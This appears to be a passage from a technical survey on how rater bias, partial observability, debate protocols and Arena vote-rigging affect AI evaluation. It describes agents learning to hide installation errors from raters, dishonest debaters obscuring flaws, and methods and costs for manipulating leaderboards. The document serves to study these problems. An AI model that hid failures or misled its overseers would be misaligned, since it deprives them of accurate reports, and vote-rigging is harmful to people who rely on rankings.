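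A biased rater adds a bonus to certain responses for reasons unrelated to their value. Suppose a confident tone earns a bonus of 2 units, and an honest but tentative response is truly worth 1 unit more than a confident wrong one. The wrong response then wins 73% of the time. But if the honest player also writes confidently, it wins 73% of the time against the same wrong response. This bias distorts the style of the responses, but honesty is still the better strategy.

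It's much worse if the bonus goes to responses that agree with a rater's false belief. A correct response can't earn that bonus, so the wrong one wins 73% of comparisons whatever the honest player does.

Adding raters averages out random errors, but it reduces bias only if the raters' biases differ. In the UK AI Security Institute's research agenda, *Cognitive Science* lists people's prior beliefs, limited attention, flawed reasoning and moral blind spots as possible sources of systematic error. *Computational Complexity Theory*, another part of the agenda, adds that such biases are highly correlated between raters and over time.

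### A rater who sometimes misses the error

Raters with little time or skill may judge well when they spot a problem and badly when they don't. Suppose one model gives an honest response and the other a polished response with a hidden error. The rater notices the error with probability *q* and then always prefers the honest response. Otherwise the polished response wins 70% of the time. The honest response's win rate is

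$$q+0.3(1-q)=0.3+0.7q,$$

which is more than half only if *q* exceeds 2/7, or about 29%. Below that, the equilibrium of the game between these two responses always gives the wrong one, and a player who deviates to honesty loses more often than it wins.

If the polished response wins a share *s* of the comparisons in which the rater misses the error, the threshold is 1 − 1/(2*s*), which is never above one half. Honesty is therefore the better strategy whenever the rater notices more than half of the errors, however persuasive they are.

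*q* depends partly on what the competing model writes. Suppose the rater has time to check six randomly chosen claims, and exactly one claim in the wrong response is false.

| Claims in the wrong response | Chance of noticing the error | Win rate of the honest response |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60% | 72% |
| 20 | 30% | 51% |
| 21 | 28.6% | 50% |
| 30 | 20% | 44% |
| 60 | 10% | 37% |

A rival with 20 claims can get past the threshold by adding two more true ones.

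A competing model can also cheat selectively. Suppose raters notice 60% of errors on half of all prompts and 10% on the other half. They notice 35% on average, which is above the threshold, so a model that is always honest beats one that always cheats 54.5% of the time. But a model that cheats only on the second half ties with the honest model on the first half and wins 63% of comparisons on the second, or 56.5% overall. A high average *q* therefore gives little protection against a model that cheats only where raters are likely to miss errors.

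Below the threshold, a majority vote picks the honest response less often than a single rater does. With *q* at 25%, the honest response wins 47.5% of single votes, but a majority of 101 independent raters would choose it only about 31% of the time. Letting raters talk to each other could work better. The chance that at least one of five raters notices the error is 76%. If that rater convinces the others, and the polished response still wins 70% of the time when nobody notices, the honest response wins 83% of the time.

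### What the rater cannot see

Even careful raters can't judge events they don't see. Lang and colleagues study raters who see only part of what a model did. In their setup, the rater forms a belief about the rest, works out each behaviour's expected value under that belief, and chooses between them by the Bradley–Terry formula. Ordinary RLHF then trains the policy to maximise how good its behaviour looks to the rater.

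One of their examples is an agent that installs software and can suppress error messages. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the installation fails on half of all machines. Success is worth 6 to the user, a failure with a visible error is worth −5, and a hidden failure is worth −6. An agent that shows errors is then worth 0.5 on average, and one that hides them is worth 0.

The rater sees only the log. When the log doesn't mention the installation, the rater thinks it equally likely that the agent hid a failure (−6) or never tried (0), so the silent log seems worth −3. Hiding errors then appears to be worth 1.5 on average. If an agent that hides errors and one that doesn't face the same machine, they tie when the installation succeeds, and the one that hides errors wins 88% of the time when the installation fails. Overall, it wins 69% of comparisons.

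To define what has gone wrong, let *G*(*s*) be the true value of a sequence of events and *G*_obs(*s*) its value as it appears to the rater. The two possible errors are

$$E^+(s)=\max\big(0,\,G_{\text{obs}}(s)-G(s)\big),\qquad E^-(s)=\max\big(0,\,G(s)-G_{\text{obs}}(s)\big).$$

A policy shows *deceptive inflation*, relative to a reference policy, if it makes the rater overestimate more on average (a higher *E*⁺) and looks better to the rater. Hiding errors meets this definition because it raises the average overestimate from 0 to 1.5 and the apparent value from 0.5 to 1.5.

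In the other failure, *overjustification*, a policy reduces the rater's underestimates (a lower *E*⁻) but has a lower true value. Suppose an installation always succeeds, and the log stays empty unless the agent turns on detailed messages. Success with an empty log is worth 6, and success with a long log is worth 5 because the user has to read it. A rater who thinks an empty log is equally likely to mean success or no attempt values it at 3, so the agent learns to produce the long log. Lang and colleagues compare this to a doctoral student who spends a whole meeting proving that last week's work was done, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

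These two failures are provably the only ones possible when events fully determine what the rater sees. A policy that looks best to the rater but isn't truly best must then show at least one of them relative to any truly best policy that doesn't also look best. The result covers DPO as well as RLHF, but it doesn't limit how much value users lose or protect against a competitor that hides its errors.

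If the rater knew exactly how the policy behaves and reasoned perfectly, apparent and true value would agree on average. Arena's voters don't have that knowledge, because the models are anonymous. A developer could try to correct for raters' beliefs. Lang and colleagues tested this in four small settings with a simulated rater whose beliefs they knew. The corrected method found the best policy in three, and ordinary RLHF found it in none. They attributed one of these successes to luck, because the comparisons there didn't contain enough information to identify the right values. With real raters, a developer would also have to work out each person's beliefs. The tests check the mathematics but not how people judge agents. Lang and colleagues cite separate training experiments in which models learned to mislead people.

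### Debate and obfuscated arguments

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way to supervise models more capable than their supervisors. Two models argue for different answers in front of a weaker judge, each pointing out the other's errors, and the model that convinces the judge wins. The central claim is that honesty is an equilibrium strategy, because an opponent can win by exposing a lie but has no real flaw to expose in an honest argument.

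*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a large change to a computer program. One model writes the code, and the other says that a particular function returns the wrong value. They argue about smaller and smaller steps until the dispute is about which version of a library is installed, which a person can look up. In the earlier example, this would raise *q* close to 1 without requiring the rater to read the whole response.

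For a debate to reliably help the judge, the judge must be able to check something at the end. *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform? (2025)* models debaters who only want to persuade. The model has a "babbling" equilibrium, in which the arguments contain no useful information for the judge, so debate isn't guaranteed to lower the judge's error rate.

The original proof of honest debate also assumes that both players have unlimited computing power, so an honest player can always tell which part of a false argument is wrong. Without that assumption, as Beth Barnes described in 2020, a dishonest player can split an easy question into parts so difficult that neither player can find the false one, even when both know it exists. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem, and it arose in debates between people before anyone had a theory of how to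 avoid it.

The standard example uses a very large number that is the product of two secret primes. Both players can use a fast test to learn that the number isn't prime. The dishonest player says it is prime, divides the possible factors into ten ranges, and claims that none of the ranges contains a factor. To refute this, the honest player would have to identify a range that contains one, and no known method can factor such numbers in a reasonable time. If the dishonest player divides each chosen range into ten again, an opponent who guesses has a one-in-a-million chance of reaching the error after six rounds.

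The judge can't solve this by ruling against anyone whose argument is too long to check, because someone who correctly says that a number is prime could present the same ten ranges.

### How prover–estimator debate responds

Brown-Cohen and colleagues change the players' jobs so that nobody has to find the hidden flaw. The prover answers the question and splits its answer into subclaims. The estimator says how likely the subclaims are to be true, including how their probabilities depend on each other. The prover then picks one subclaim. In the next round, it bets that the estimator's probability for that subclaim is too high or too low, and splits the subclaim further. If the estimator's new probabilities disagree with the old one in the direction the prover bet on, the prover gains and the estimator loses the same amount. In the last round, a human judgment replaces the new probabilities.

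In the example with the large number, the estimator can assume that exactly one of the ten subclaims is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one, which gives each a 90% chance of being true. This is consistent with its estimate that the number isn't prime. The range the prover picks probably contains no factor, so the 90% is off by only ten percentage points, and the prover can gain little from this error.

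However, a dishonest estimator can use the same reply against an honest prover. It can be completely wrong about the main claim while being only slightly wrong about each subclaim. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require arguments to be ρ-stable, meaning that whenever each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε. They corrected this definition in a version dated July 2026, after finding an error in the earlier proof.

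An argument that needs all ten subclaims to be true has ρ = 10. Suppose instead that a conclusion holds if most of nine studies support it, and six do. Two of the six would have to be wrong to overturn it, so ρ is 3. If only five support it, one mistake is enough to overturn it, and ρ is 5.

Under the theorem, an honest prover that knows the answer to every subclaim and has a stable argument earns a positive average payoff against any estimator. For a dishonest prover, the theorem guarantees only that some estimator can keep its average payoff low. That estimator depends on the prover's strategy, so it may fail if the prover changes strategy. The theorem therefore uses a Stackelberg equilibrium with the prover as leader. At such an equilibrium, the prover answers nearly all questions correctly, but the theorem doesn't identify which ones it gets wrong.

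The estimator also needs more computing power than the prover. The proof's limit on the estimator's size includes the factor $2^{3q}/\eta^2$, where *q* is now the number of subclaims and η is the allowed error in the payoff. For the nine studies, with five rounds of splitting, an honest prover's guaranteed payoff is 1/729. If η can be no larger than that, the factor is at least about 70 trillion. An actual estimator might need far less computing power, but the proof doesn't show how to train one, because it constructs the estimator using correct answers that the players don't have.

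Stability may be just as hard to get. AISI expects most real arguments to have at least one unstable step, such as the initial interpretation of the question.

### A guarantee for every question

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) removes the dependence on the other player's strategy. The first player splits a claim into subclaims and answers each one. The opponent checks how sensitive the conclusion is to mistakes in those answers, and the first player loses immediately if the argument isn't ρ-stable. Otherwise the opponent picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities calculated from the structure of the argument. They repeat this for *d* rounds, and then the judge checks the last answer.

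Of the nine studies, six supposedly support the conclusion, and the opponent picks one of those six. If the conclusion is false, at least two of the six answers must be wrong, so the opponent has at least a one in three chance of picking a wrong one. Over five rounds, a single debate exposes a wrong initial answer with probability at least 1/3⁵, or 1 in 243. This holds on every question and against every dishonest strategy, so honesty is a dominant strategy, meaning it is best whatever the other player does. The honest player still needs a stable argument and the ability to answer its subclaims.

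A single debate has only a 1 in 243 chance of catching the wrong answer, so the players have to repeat it. About 168 repetitions give an even chance of catching the wrong answer at least once. Li and colleagues also prove that no method can do much better if it only consults human judgment one question at a time. If every step of an argument has a sensitivity of at least 3 and its smallest questions are all different, the opponent and judge together need at least 122 human judgments to be right three times out of four.

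Both this proof and the one for prover–estimator debate define the correct answer to each of the smallest questions as whatever the human judge says, so neither accounts for judges' mistakes. If the judge gets 1% of those questions wrong, an honest player would lose at least one of 168 debates about 82% of the time. The developer could allow a few losses, but would need to know the judge's error rate quite accurately to tell whether they came from the judge's mistakes or the player's dishonesty.

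Predictable mistakes are worse because the first player chooses how to split the question, so it can steer the debate towards small questions that people tend to get wrong. It then wins under the theorem's definition of correctness. AISI lists how to block this as an open problem.

### Tests with human judges

According to AISI, nobody had tested prover–estimator debate empirically when it wrote its agenda. But researchers have tested simpler debates, in which people read the arguments and choose an answer.

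In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested whether debate can overcome a false prior belief, the kind of bias that an honest response can't imitate. They chose little-known scientific and technological topics and arranged for about half the human judges to start with a mistaken general view. After reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, judges chose the correct statement 57.6% of the time, up from 41.3%. Debate therefore helped them correct their beliefs, but they were still wrong in more than two debates out of five. When a single model argued for one of the two statements, accuracy didn't change significantly (51% before, 49% after).

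In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) studied how style affects verdicts. They had 369 people read debates about who committed the crime in a detective story. In most of the debates, one side used extra length, jargon, logical fallacies or an early framing of the case to influence the reader. These techniques moved verdicts towards the side that used them by 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2), even though the other side could reply. The study was too small to show an effect for any one technique. It may also overstate the average effect, because Liu and colleagues kept only manipulated debates that had already swayed at least one of six language models.

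Judges also identified the culprit more often when the side accusing the culprit spoke first (63% of the time) than when it spoke second (41%).

About 30% of participants could tell which side was using the technique. That is close to 2/7, but it isn't an estimate of *q*, because correct sides used the techniques too, so noticing a technique didn't necessarily mean noticing an error. People who identified the manipulating side still chose it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else, so noticing the technique didn't settle the verdict in the way the example assumes. The difference may not come from noticing, since participants answered the question about bias after giving their verdict, and those who had already rejected one side may have been quicker to call it biased.

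Neither study trained the debaters to win. Carro and colleagues assigned their debaters a position, and Liu and colleagues chose the persuasive techniques themselves. A model trained against the same judges for long enough could find techniques that work better, and its opponent could learn better ways to expose them.

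## Experiments on recorded leaderboard votes

The theorems show that false votes, extra entries and well-chosen prompts can change a Bradley–Terry ranking, but they do not show how many are needed to change a real leaderboard. Several research groups have estimated this from votes that Arena has published, without tampering with the live ranking. Most of them add, remove or reverse votes in a copy of the data, refit the scores and compare the new ranking with the original.

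### Voting whenever one model appears

In *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025) used about 1.7 million recorded Arena votes to simulate an attacker who wants to move one model up or down the leaderboard. The attacker submits prompts, votes for or against that model whenever it appears, and doesn't vote otherwise.

Arena's anonymous voting gives little protection. In tests on 22 models, the researchers could tell whether a response came from a chosen model with more than 95% accuracy in most cases. The simulations assume 95% accuracy and led to costs like these, where an interaction is any prompt the attacker submits, with or without a vote:

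| Change in rank | False votes | Interactions |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o, 1st to 2nd | 557 | 35,000 |
| GPT-4o, 3rd to 4th | 3,125 | 196,000 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 5th to 1st | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| LLaMA-13B, 129th to 125th | 381 | 24,000 |

Moving a model one place on the leaderboard usually took fewer than 1,000 votes. GPT-4o was harder to move than LLaMA-13B because it already had 77,509 votes, compared with 2,443, so each new vote changed its score less.

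The published vote counts may be too low because they seem to leave out votes cast when the attacker mistakes another model for the target. The target is absent from about 98% of comparisons, and an attacker with a 5% false-alarm rate would wrongly recognise it in 5% to 10% of those. These mistaken votes would outnumber the correct ones, but the published counts are only about 1.6% of the interactions, which is how often the target appears.

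On a site without defences, the attack would cost about $440, almost all of it spent learning to recognise the target model. Huang, Nasr and colleagues stress that Arena has always had some defences, including bot detection. They also point out that providers can recognise their own models more easily than outsiders, so a provider can promote its own model more easily than it can demote a rival's.

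### Why votes on other models count

An attacker who votes only when the target model appears wastes most interactions. In *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, Min, Pang and colleagues (2025) studied an attacker who instead votes on nearly every comparison, including those without the target.

These votes matter because a rank depends on the gaps between scores. Suppose a leaderboard has *K* equally strong models and *n* votes on every pair. One more vote then raises the winner's score by about 2/(*nK*), lowers the loser's by the same amount, and leaves the others unchanged. If A is just behind B, different votes have these effects:

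| Extra vote | How much closer A gets to B |
|---|---|
| A beats B | 4/(*nK*) |
| A beats another model | 2/(*nK*) |
| Another model beats B | 2/(*nK*) |
| Neither A nor B takes part | 0 |

B's loss to a third model therefore helps A catch up with B as much as A's own win over a third model does. With 129 models and 1.7 million votes spread evenly, either kind of vote narrows the gap by about 0.013 points on Arena's scale. Closing a ten-point gap would take about 760 of these votes, or about 380 wins for A over B. An attacker who wants A to pass ten rivals can use votes against any of them, so many more comparisons are useful.

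Min and colleagues tested both approaches on about 1.7 million recorded votes, adding 20,000 comparisons and assuming that the attacker knew every model's name. Voting only when the target model appeared raised its rank by four places on average, while voting on other pairs as well raised it by about ten.

The two studies count votes differently. The other study would call Min and colleagues' 20,000 "votes" interactions, and with 129 models, the target would appear in only about 310 of them. A four-place rise from 310 votes is close to the other study's result, where 381 votes moved LLaMA-13B four places, so the studies broadly agree. Min and colleagues say that hundreds of new votes can improve a model's rank, but their ten-place gains took 20,000.

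The attack also worked under conditions less favorable to the attacker. When the attacker couldn't identify the models in half the comparisons, the gain fell from about ten places to between four and six. When the target model never appeared, it still rose by five or six places. Adding 100,000 votes from other users reduced the gain by at most about two places.

In a smaller test with 25 models and about 23,000 votes, the attacker had to identify the models from their responses. An attacker with the full voting history raised the target model by about five places on average, and one who saw only the public scores raised it by about three. Min and colleagues also tried their identification method on 360 responses from Arena itself, and it identified the correct model for 328 (91%).

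Fleisig and colleagues added up to 10,000 false votes to a dataset of about 100,000, covering 55 models. When they chose each vote by recalculating the leaderboard, one model rose 20 places and 23 models rose more than ten. Their faster rule of thumb, described earlier, raised models by at most 15 places but moved 15 into the top five instead of eight. Gains of two or three places usually took fewer than 2,000 votes. These results assume that the attacker recognises the models. The researchers' methods for identifying models were more than 80% precise for those with public weights but about 40% to 50% accurate for those available through a paid interface.

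### Defences against false votes

Huang, Nasr and colleagues write the cost of an attack as

$$\left\lceil \frac{N}{m}\right\rceil c_{\text{account}} + N c_{\text{action}} + c_{\text{detector}},$$

where *N* is the number of actions, *m* is the number each account may take, and the last term is the cost of learning to recognise the target. Requiring users to log in makes each account more expensive, and rate limits increase the number of accounts needed. CAPTCHAs (puzzles meant to stop bots) raise the cost of each action. Logging in may also change who votes and what they ask, which would affect the honest part of the ranking.

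Arena could also reject or give less weight to prompts that users have submitted before. In the researchers' cost model, the attacker would then pay about $2.20 to prepare each new prompt. At that price, the 35,000 interactions needed to move ChatGPT-4o out of first place would cost about $77,000. But Min and colleagues identified models with about 79% accuracy, among 25 models, on prompts they hadn't prepared for. If that accuracy holds with more models, the attack could cost much less.

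A leaderboard can also look for users whose votes are unusual. Huang, Nasr and colleagues calculate how likely each user's votes would be if the user were honest, and flag those in the least likely 1%, so the test also flags about 1% of honest users. It catches an attacker who votes at random when the target model is absent, but not one who follows the public ranking on those comparisons. Publishing slightly false scores would help catch the second attacker, who would follow the wrong ranking, but it would also show everyone else the wrong ranking.

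Min and colleagues found that the test detected one version of their attack, but adding about 20% ordinary votes lowered the detection rate to 20% and reduced the attacker's gain by less than 15%. The version that used only public scores was hard to detect even without added ordinary votes.

Another defense discarded votes for a model in any matchup that, judging by past results, it should lose at least 70% of the time. The attack still gained six or seven places, compared with about ten without the filter. The filter also removes genuine upsets. If a model wins a quarter of its comparisons with a stronger opponent, the filter deletes all those wins, and the remaining votes show it losing every time.

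Suspending users who repeat the same response many times in a row worked better against an attacker who abstains whenever the target is absent, cutting the gain by 80%. Fleisig and colleagues similarly suggest limiting how many comparisons people can view without voting. Neither measure would help much against an attacker who votes on nearly everything. Adjusting scores for response length, as Arena does on one version of its leaderboard, didn't stop the attack, which still raised the target about four places on average.

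### Adding models to help another

In Fleisig and colleagues' next experiment, the attacker submits models instead of votes. For each target model, the researchers looked for the model whose copies would help it most, then added up to ten copies with results identical to the original's. Most gains were between one and seven places, but one target rose from 19th to fourth.

The average model in this dataset took part in about 3,600 comparisons, so ten copies with the same record would add about 36,000 votes, more than three times as many as the false-vote attack. The attacker wouldn't have to cast these votes, but Arena would have to list the copies and show each one often enough to collect them. The most useful model to copy might also belong to another company.

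Removing a model from a leaderboard can also change how the others rank. In *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026) removed the most influential model from a dataset of 64 models and 57,477 votes. This changed the rank of 28 of the remaining models, one of them by ten places. The most influential models tended to be those compared with the most other models. A platform can therefore reorder its leaderboard by retiring such a model, even if it does not mean to favour anyone.

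Fleisig and colleagues propose a defence based on the variant of the Borda count used in Nauru. They rank models by head-to-head results, then give the wins of the model in position *r* a weight of

$$(1-\beta)+\frac{\beta}{r}.$$

A β of 0 gives the ordinary Bradley–Terry ranking. At 0.75, the value they found gave the best trade-off, a win by the top model counts nearly four times as much as a win by the 55th, so extra weak models have less influence. With reweighting, the largest gain from added copies fell from 15 places to eight, but the average gain rose slightly, from 2.74 places to 2.81. Reweighting also gives a weak model less credit for beating a strong one, even when every vote is honest.

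### Copies that get lucky

A real copy would collect its own votes, so its score would differ slightly from the original's by chance. In *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas*, Hays, Li and colleagues (2026) study what a provider gains from these chance differences. They assume that voters are honest and follow the Bradley–Terry formula exactly, which is the best case for the current system. The provider wants one of its models to finish first on a leaderboard it cares about, such as the overall ranking or the open-weight ranking.

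Adding a copy of a model to the leaderboard has two effects. The *lottery-ticket effect* is that the provider gets another chance at a lucky score. The *new-competitor effect* is that every other model is also compared with the copy, which can slightly raise or lower any score, including the original's.

The lottery-ticket effect can be estimated from the chance variation in a model's score, which has a standard deviation of about 11 points after 1,000 votes. On average, the higher-scoring of two identical models will score about 6 points above its true strength, and the highest-scoring of six about 14 points above. In the sample Arena ranking described earlier, neighbouring models in the top ten were about 7 points apart, so adding a second copy would raise a model by about one place, and by more where scores are closer together.

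Hays and colleagues prove that, with enough models and enough votes per pair, a provider gains by copying any model that has a reasonable chance of winning, unless the provider is already almost certain to win. If ten providers each enter one equally good model, each wins 10% of the time. If one of them enters five copies of its model instead, it wins 5/14 of the time, or about 36%.

The researchers also ran simulations based on Arena's scores from 1 January 2026. They treated the published scores as the models' true strengths and generated new votes from them, rather than replaying recorded votes. With one extra copy, some models rose by seven or more places. The largest gains were on the coding, expert and multi-turn leaderboards, which have fewer than 30 votes per pair. Gains were much smaller on the main text leaderboard, and almost disappeared for the very best and very worst models,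 whose scores are further apart.

### Asking providers to rank their own models

Hays and colleagues propose a mechanism called You-Rank-We-Rank. Each provider ranks its own models, and Arena fits scores to the votes as usual. Arena then lowers each model's score, if necessary, to the lowest score among the models its provider ranked above it.

Suppose a provider enters two identical models and ranks the first above the second. It has to choose this order before seeing the votes. If the first then earns 1,195 points and the second 1,208, both end up with 1,195. If the scores are reversed, the first keeps its 1,208. Either way, the provider's best score is what the first model earned, so entering the copy doesn't raise it. Arena doesn't have to identify copies for this to work.

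The new-competitor effect remains. Hays and colleagues say that a provider can gain at most an amount proportional to 1/√*s* by doing anything other than entering each distinct model once, where *s* is the number of votes per pair. Four times as many votes would halve that limit. The lemma behind the result has a further term, however, and bounds the new-competitor effect by

$$\frac{C}{\sqrt{m}}+\frac{C_m}{\sqrt{s}},$$

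where *m* is the number of models. The guarantee therefore needs a large field as well as many votes. Since the constants have no stated values, it doesn't translate into a number of places on Arena. In the simulations, the average gain from copying was close to zero, though some models on the smaller leaderboards still gained about two places.

You-Rank-We-Rank also made the simulated rankings more accurate, even when providers made moderate mistakes about their own models. A provider may still have reasons to misreport. Suppose its best model is closed and its second-best is open-weight and close to winning the open-weight leaderboard. If the provider ranks them honestly and the closed model gets an unluckily low score, the correction lowers the open model's score too. Hays and colleagues show that applying the correction separately within each leaderboard removes this incentive, but the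 same two models could then appear in different orders on different leaderboards. Another version ignores a provider's ranking of two models once their confidence intervals no longer overlap, so that enough votes can correct a false report.

The mechanism is also designed for models that all enter together. On a live site, a provider could enter copies of a model one at a time, ranking each above the last, until one scored well by chance.

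You-Rank-We-Rank gives no protection when raters' choices don't follow the Bradley–Terry formula. In the earlier example of A′, the flawed copy that broke a tie in A's favour, the provider can honestly rank A above A′, so A keeps its lead. Fleisig and colleagues' experiment concerns this kind of gain, because their copies repeat the original's results and so can't score higher by chance.

### Choosing what to ask

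Fleisig and colleagues also tested whether an attacker could raise a model's rank by asking questions that suit it, which doesn't require recognising any model or casting a false vote. Using languages as an example, they found the language in which each model ranked highest and added up to 10,000 copies of existing comparisons in that language. Reka Core rose from 33rd to 18th with Hungarian prompts, and Llama 3.1 8B from 38th to 23rd with Croatian ones. In some cases, 500 prompts were enough to change a model's rank.

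Some of these gains may come from luck. A language needed only 20 recorded comparisons to qualify, and with 55 models in the data, a model could look strong in a language after winning two or three comparisons. Copying those results thousands of times makes a few lucky wins look like skill. New prompts on a live site would produce new results, and the advantage might disappear. But luck probably doesn't explain all of the gains, because much broader categories, such as mathematics and creative writing, still produced gains of up to 14 places.

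Adding copies of a helpful model and then choosing prompts raised one model by 45 places, the largest effect in any of these studies. But only nine of the 55 models rose by more than ten places under this combined attack, compared with 23 under false voting.

A leaderboard could limit this attack by grouping similar prompts and giving each group equal weight. Ten thousand Hungarian prompts would then count no more than a hundred would. But Hungarian would also count as much as English, which may not reflect what users need, and a few votes in a rare language could strongly affect the ranking. Someone also has to choose the groups, and an attacker can look for a category of prompts that is spread across several groups.

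Liu, Gemp and colleagues (2025) propose ratings that are unaffected by repetition among prompts or models in *Re-evaluating Open-Ended Evaluation of Large Language Models*. They treat evaluation as a three-player game. One player picks a prompt, and the other two, called the king and the rebel, each pick a model. The king gains when a judge prefers its model's response. The rebel opposes the king and loses if it picks the same model. The prompt player gains when the judge clearly prefers one of the responses. A model's rating is how much the king would gain or lose by switching to it at equilibrium.

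Repeating a prompt a thousand times gives the prompt player no new options, so it shouldn't affect the ratings. But the game can have several equilibria, and a common way of choosing among them favours spreading probability evenly over the options. If the options are A, B and two copies of B, the three versions of B together get three quarters of the probability. Liu, Gemp and colleagues use a measure of similarity to treat them as one option, so A and B each get half.

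The researchers simulated developers who repeatedly added whichever model would get the highest rating. Under Elo ratings, new models tended to specialise in skills common in the prompts, while equilibrium ratings led to a broader mix of skills. The researchers also rated 17 real models on 500 prompts, using Gemini 1.5 Pro as the judge, which they warn may favour its own responses. They used no recorded Arena votes in that test, so it doesn't show how the ratings would have changed Arena's ranking.

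Equilibrium ratings are open to other kinds of manipulation. They don't depend on how often users ask something, so one unusual prompt that separates the models sharply could have a large influence. A provider could also enter a copy of a model that is just different enough to count as new. Adding an option that creates a cycle can change an equilibrium even when every vote is honest, as shown in the section on preference games.

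### When two votes decide first place

Rankings can also be fragile without an attacker. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, looked for the smallest number of votes whose deletion would change the leader. In a set of 57,477 Arena votes, deleting two moved GPT-4-1106-preview from second place to first, ahead of GPT-4-0125-preview. Deleting three changed which models were in the top five.

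The researchers, from MIT and IBM, estimate how much each vote affects the gap between two models' scores, because testing every possible set of votes would take far too long. They then delete the most influential votes and refit the scores exactly. This refit means every change they report is real, but the method can miss smaller sets of votes that would have the same effect.

In the two deleted votes, GPT-4-1106-preview lost to much weaker models, ranked 43rd and 45th. Such upsets matter most because a vote affects a score more when the result is more surprising. If the model should win 95% of the time, a loss pulls its score down 19 times as hard as a win pushes it up. Tamara Broderick, the study's senior author, suggests in The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns* that the voters may have clicked the wrong button or not paid attention.

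Deleting two votes can change the leader only if the top two models have nearly equal scores. On a balanced leaderboard with a dataset of this size, deleting two upsets would shift a score by less than one point. The margin of error is about 16 points for a model with the dataset's average of about 1,800 votes, so it was unclear which of the top two models was better even before the votes were deleted.

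The result differs greatly between datasets:

| Dataset | Deletions that changed the leader | Share of the data |
|---|---|---|
| Arena, human votes | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| Basketball (NBA) | 17 of 109,892 | 0.016% |
| Arena's image leaderboard | 28 of 29,845 | 0.09% |
| Arena's search leaderboard | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| Tennis (ATP) | 6 of 278 | 2.2% |
| MT-Bench, human votes | 92 of 3,355 | 2.7% |

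In MT-Bench, experts compare models' responses to 80 carefully written questions. Huang, Shen and colleagues suggest that the experts and the questions make it more robust. This may be true, but MT-Bench also compares only six models, and the gaps at the top are often larger when there are few competitors. The tennis data, which involve no experts or questions, were nearly as robust. A fairer test would have experts and ordinary users compare the same closely matched models.

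The researchers recommend better prompts, more careful raters and asking voters how confident they are. Asking about confidence would reduce the influence of half-hearted votes, but it would also help dishonest voters, who could claim to be certain every time.

Oyarhoseini and colleagues extended the analysis to adding and reversing votes. On the same 57,477 votes, they could change the leader with three reversals, nine additions or five deletions. Huang, Shen and colleagues needed only two deletions, and on a web development leaderboard they needed 18 where Oyarhoseini and colleagues needed 179. Differences in search method or in the handling of ties could explain the gaps. All these figures are upper limits, since a better search might find a smaller set of votes.

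Most of the ranking is much more stable than first place. Reversing 30 votes chosen to disrupt the whole order lowered the new ranking's correlation with the original (Kendall's τ) to about 0.985. About 15 of the 2,016 pairs among the 64 models changed order. Changing 30 votes at random had almost no effect.

### Why the costs differ so much

| Study | What changes in the data | Share of all votes | Effect |
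|---|---|---|---|
| Huang, Shen and colleagues | 2 deletions | 0.003% | New leader |
| Oyarhoseini and colleagues | 3 reversals | 0.005% | New leader |
| Huang, Nasr and colleagues | 557 new votes | 0.03% | Leader falls to second |
| Min and colleagues | 20,000 new votes | 1.2% | About ten places |
| Fleisig and colleagues | Up to 10,000 new votes | 10% | Up to 20 places |

The researchers found the smallest changes by searching all the recorded votes for the most influential ones. An attacker on a live site can't delete or reverse other people's votes and has to work with whatever pairs appear. The ranking was close enough for two deletions to change it, but this doesn't show how easy an attack would be.

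The goals also differ, and moving a model past one other with a nearly equal score takes far fewer votes than moving it past ten. Fleisig and colleagues found that false votes helped most when many models had scores just above the target's, so the same number of votes can raise a model one place in one part of the ranking and ten places in another.

Fleisig and colleagues also found that the number of false votes needed to manipulate a leaderboard rises roughly in proportion to its total number of votes. Arena's text leaderboard has more than 5 million votes, about 50 times as many as their dataset, so a gain of two or three places that took 2,000 false votes in their dataset would take about 100,000 on Arena. Newer and more specialised leaderboards with around 100,000 votes would take far fewer false votes to manipulate.

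### What a replay leaves out

A replay of recorded votes counts every false vote that the researchers add, while a live site might block the account, discard the votes or notice the model's sudden rise. The studies test some of these defences separately, but not all of them together with staff looking for attackers. When Huang, Nasr and colleagues published their study, Arena said that it knew of no attempts to manipulate the ranking. This is weak evidence that there were none, because several simulated attacks were hard to detect.

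The replays also have only one attacker. Min and colleagues included votes from other users, but only honest ones. If several providers promoted their own models, some of their false votes would cancel out, while others would add up, for example if they all voted against the same leader. A successful attack could also change which models later users vote on, because Arena shows leading models more often. The extra honest votes might then push an undeserving model back down.

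Most of the effects are changes in rank, which can exaggerate small differences in score. Anyone who checks Arena's confidence intervals would already treat the two GPT-4 versions as tied. Huang, Shen and colleagues found that rankings based on intervals can be fragile too. On some leaderboards, after a small share of the votes was deleted, the leading model was no longer alone in first place.

Oyarhoseini and colleagues used a stricter test, in which one model must overtake another by enough that their 95% intervals no longer overlap. Meeting this test took about 13 times as many changes on average. At the boundary between 22nd and 23rd place in the 57,477 votes, it still took only 12 reversals. By the usual formula for evenly matched models, 12 reversals can separate two intervals only if each model has about 150 votes or fewer, while two models with 1,800 votes each would need about 42.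 The result may therefore come from two models with unusually few votes, or from the researchers' approximate intervals.

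## Experiments with language models as judges

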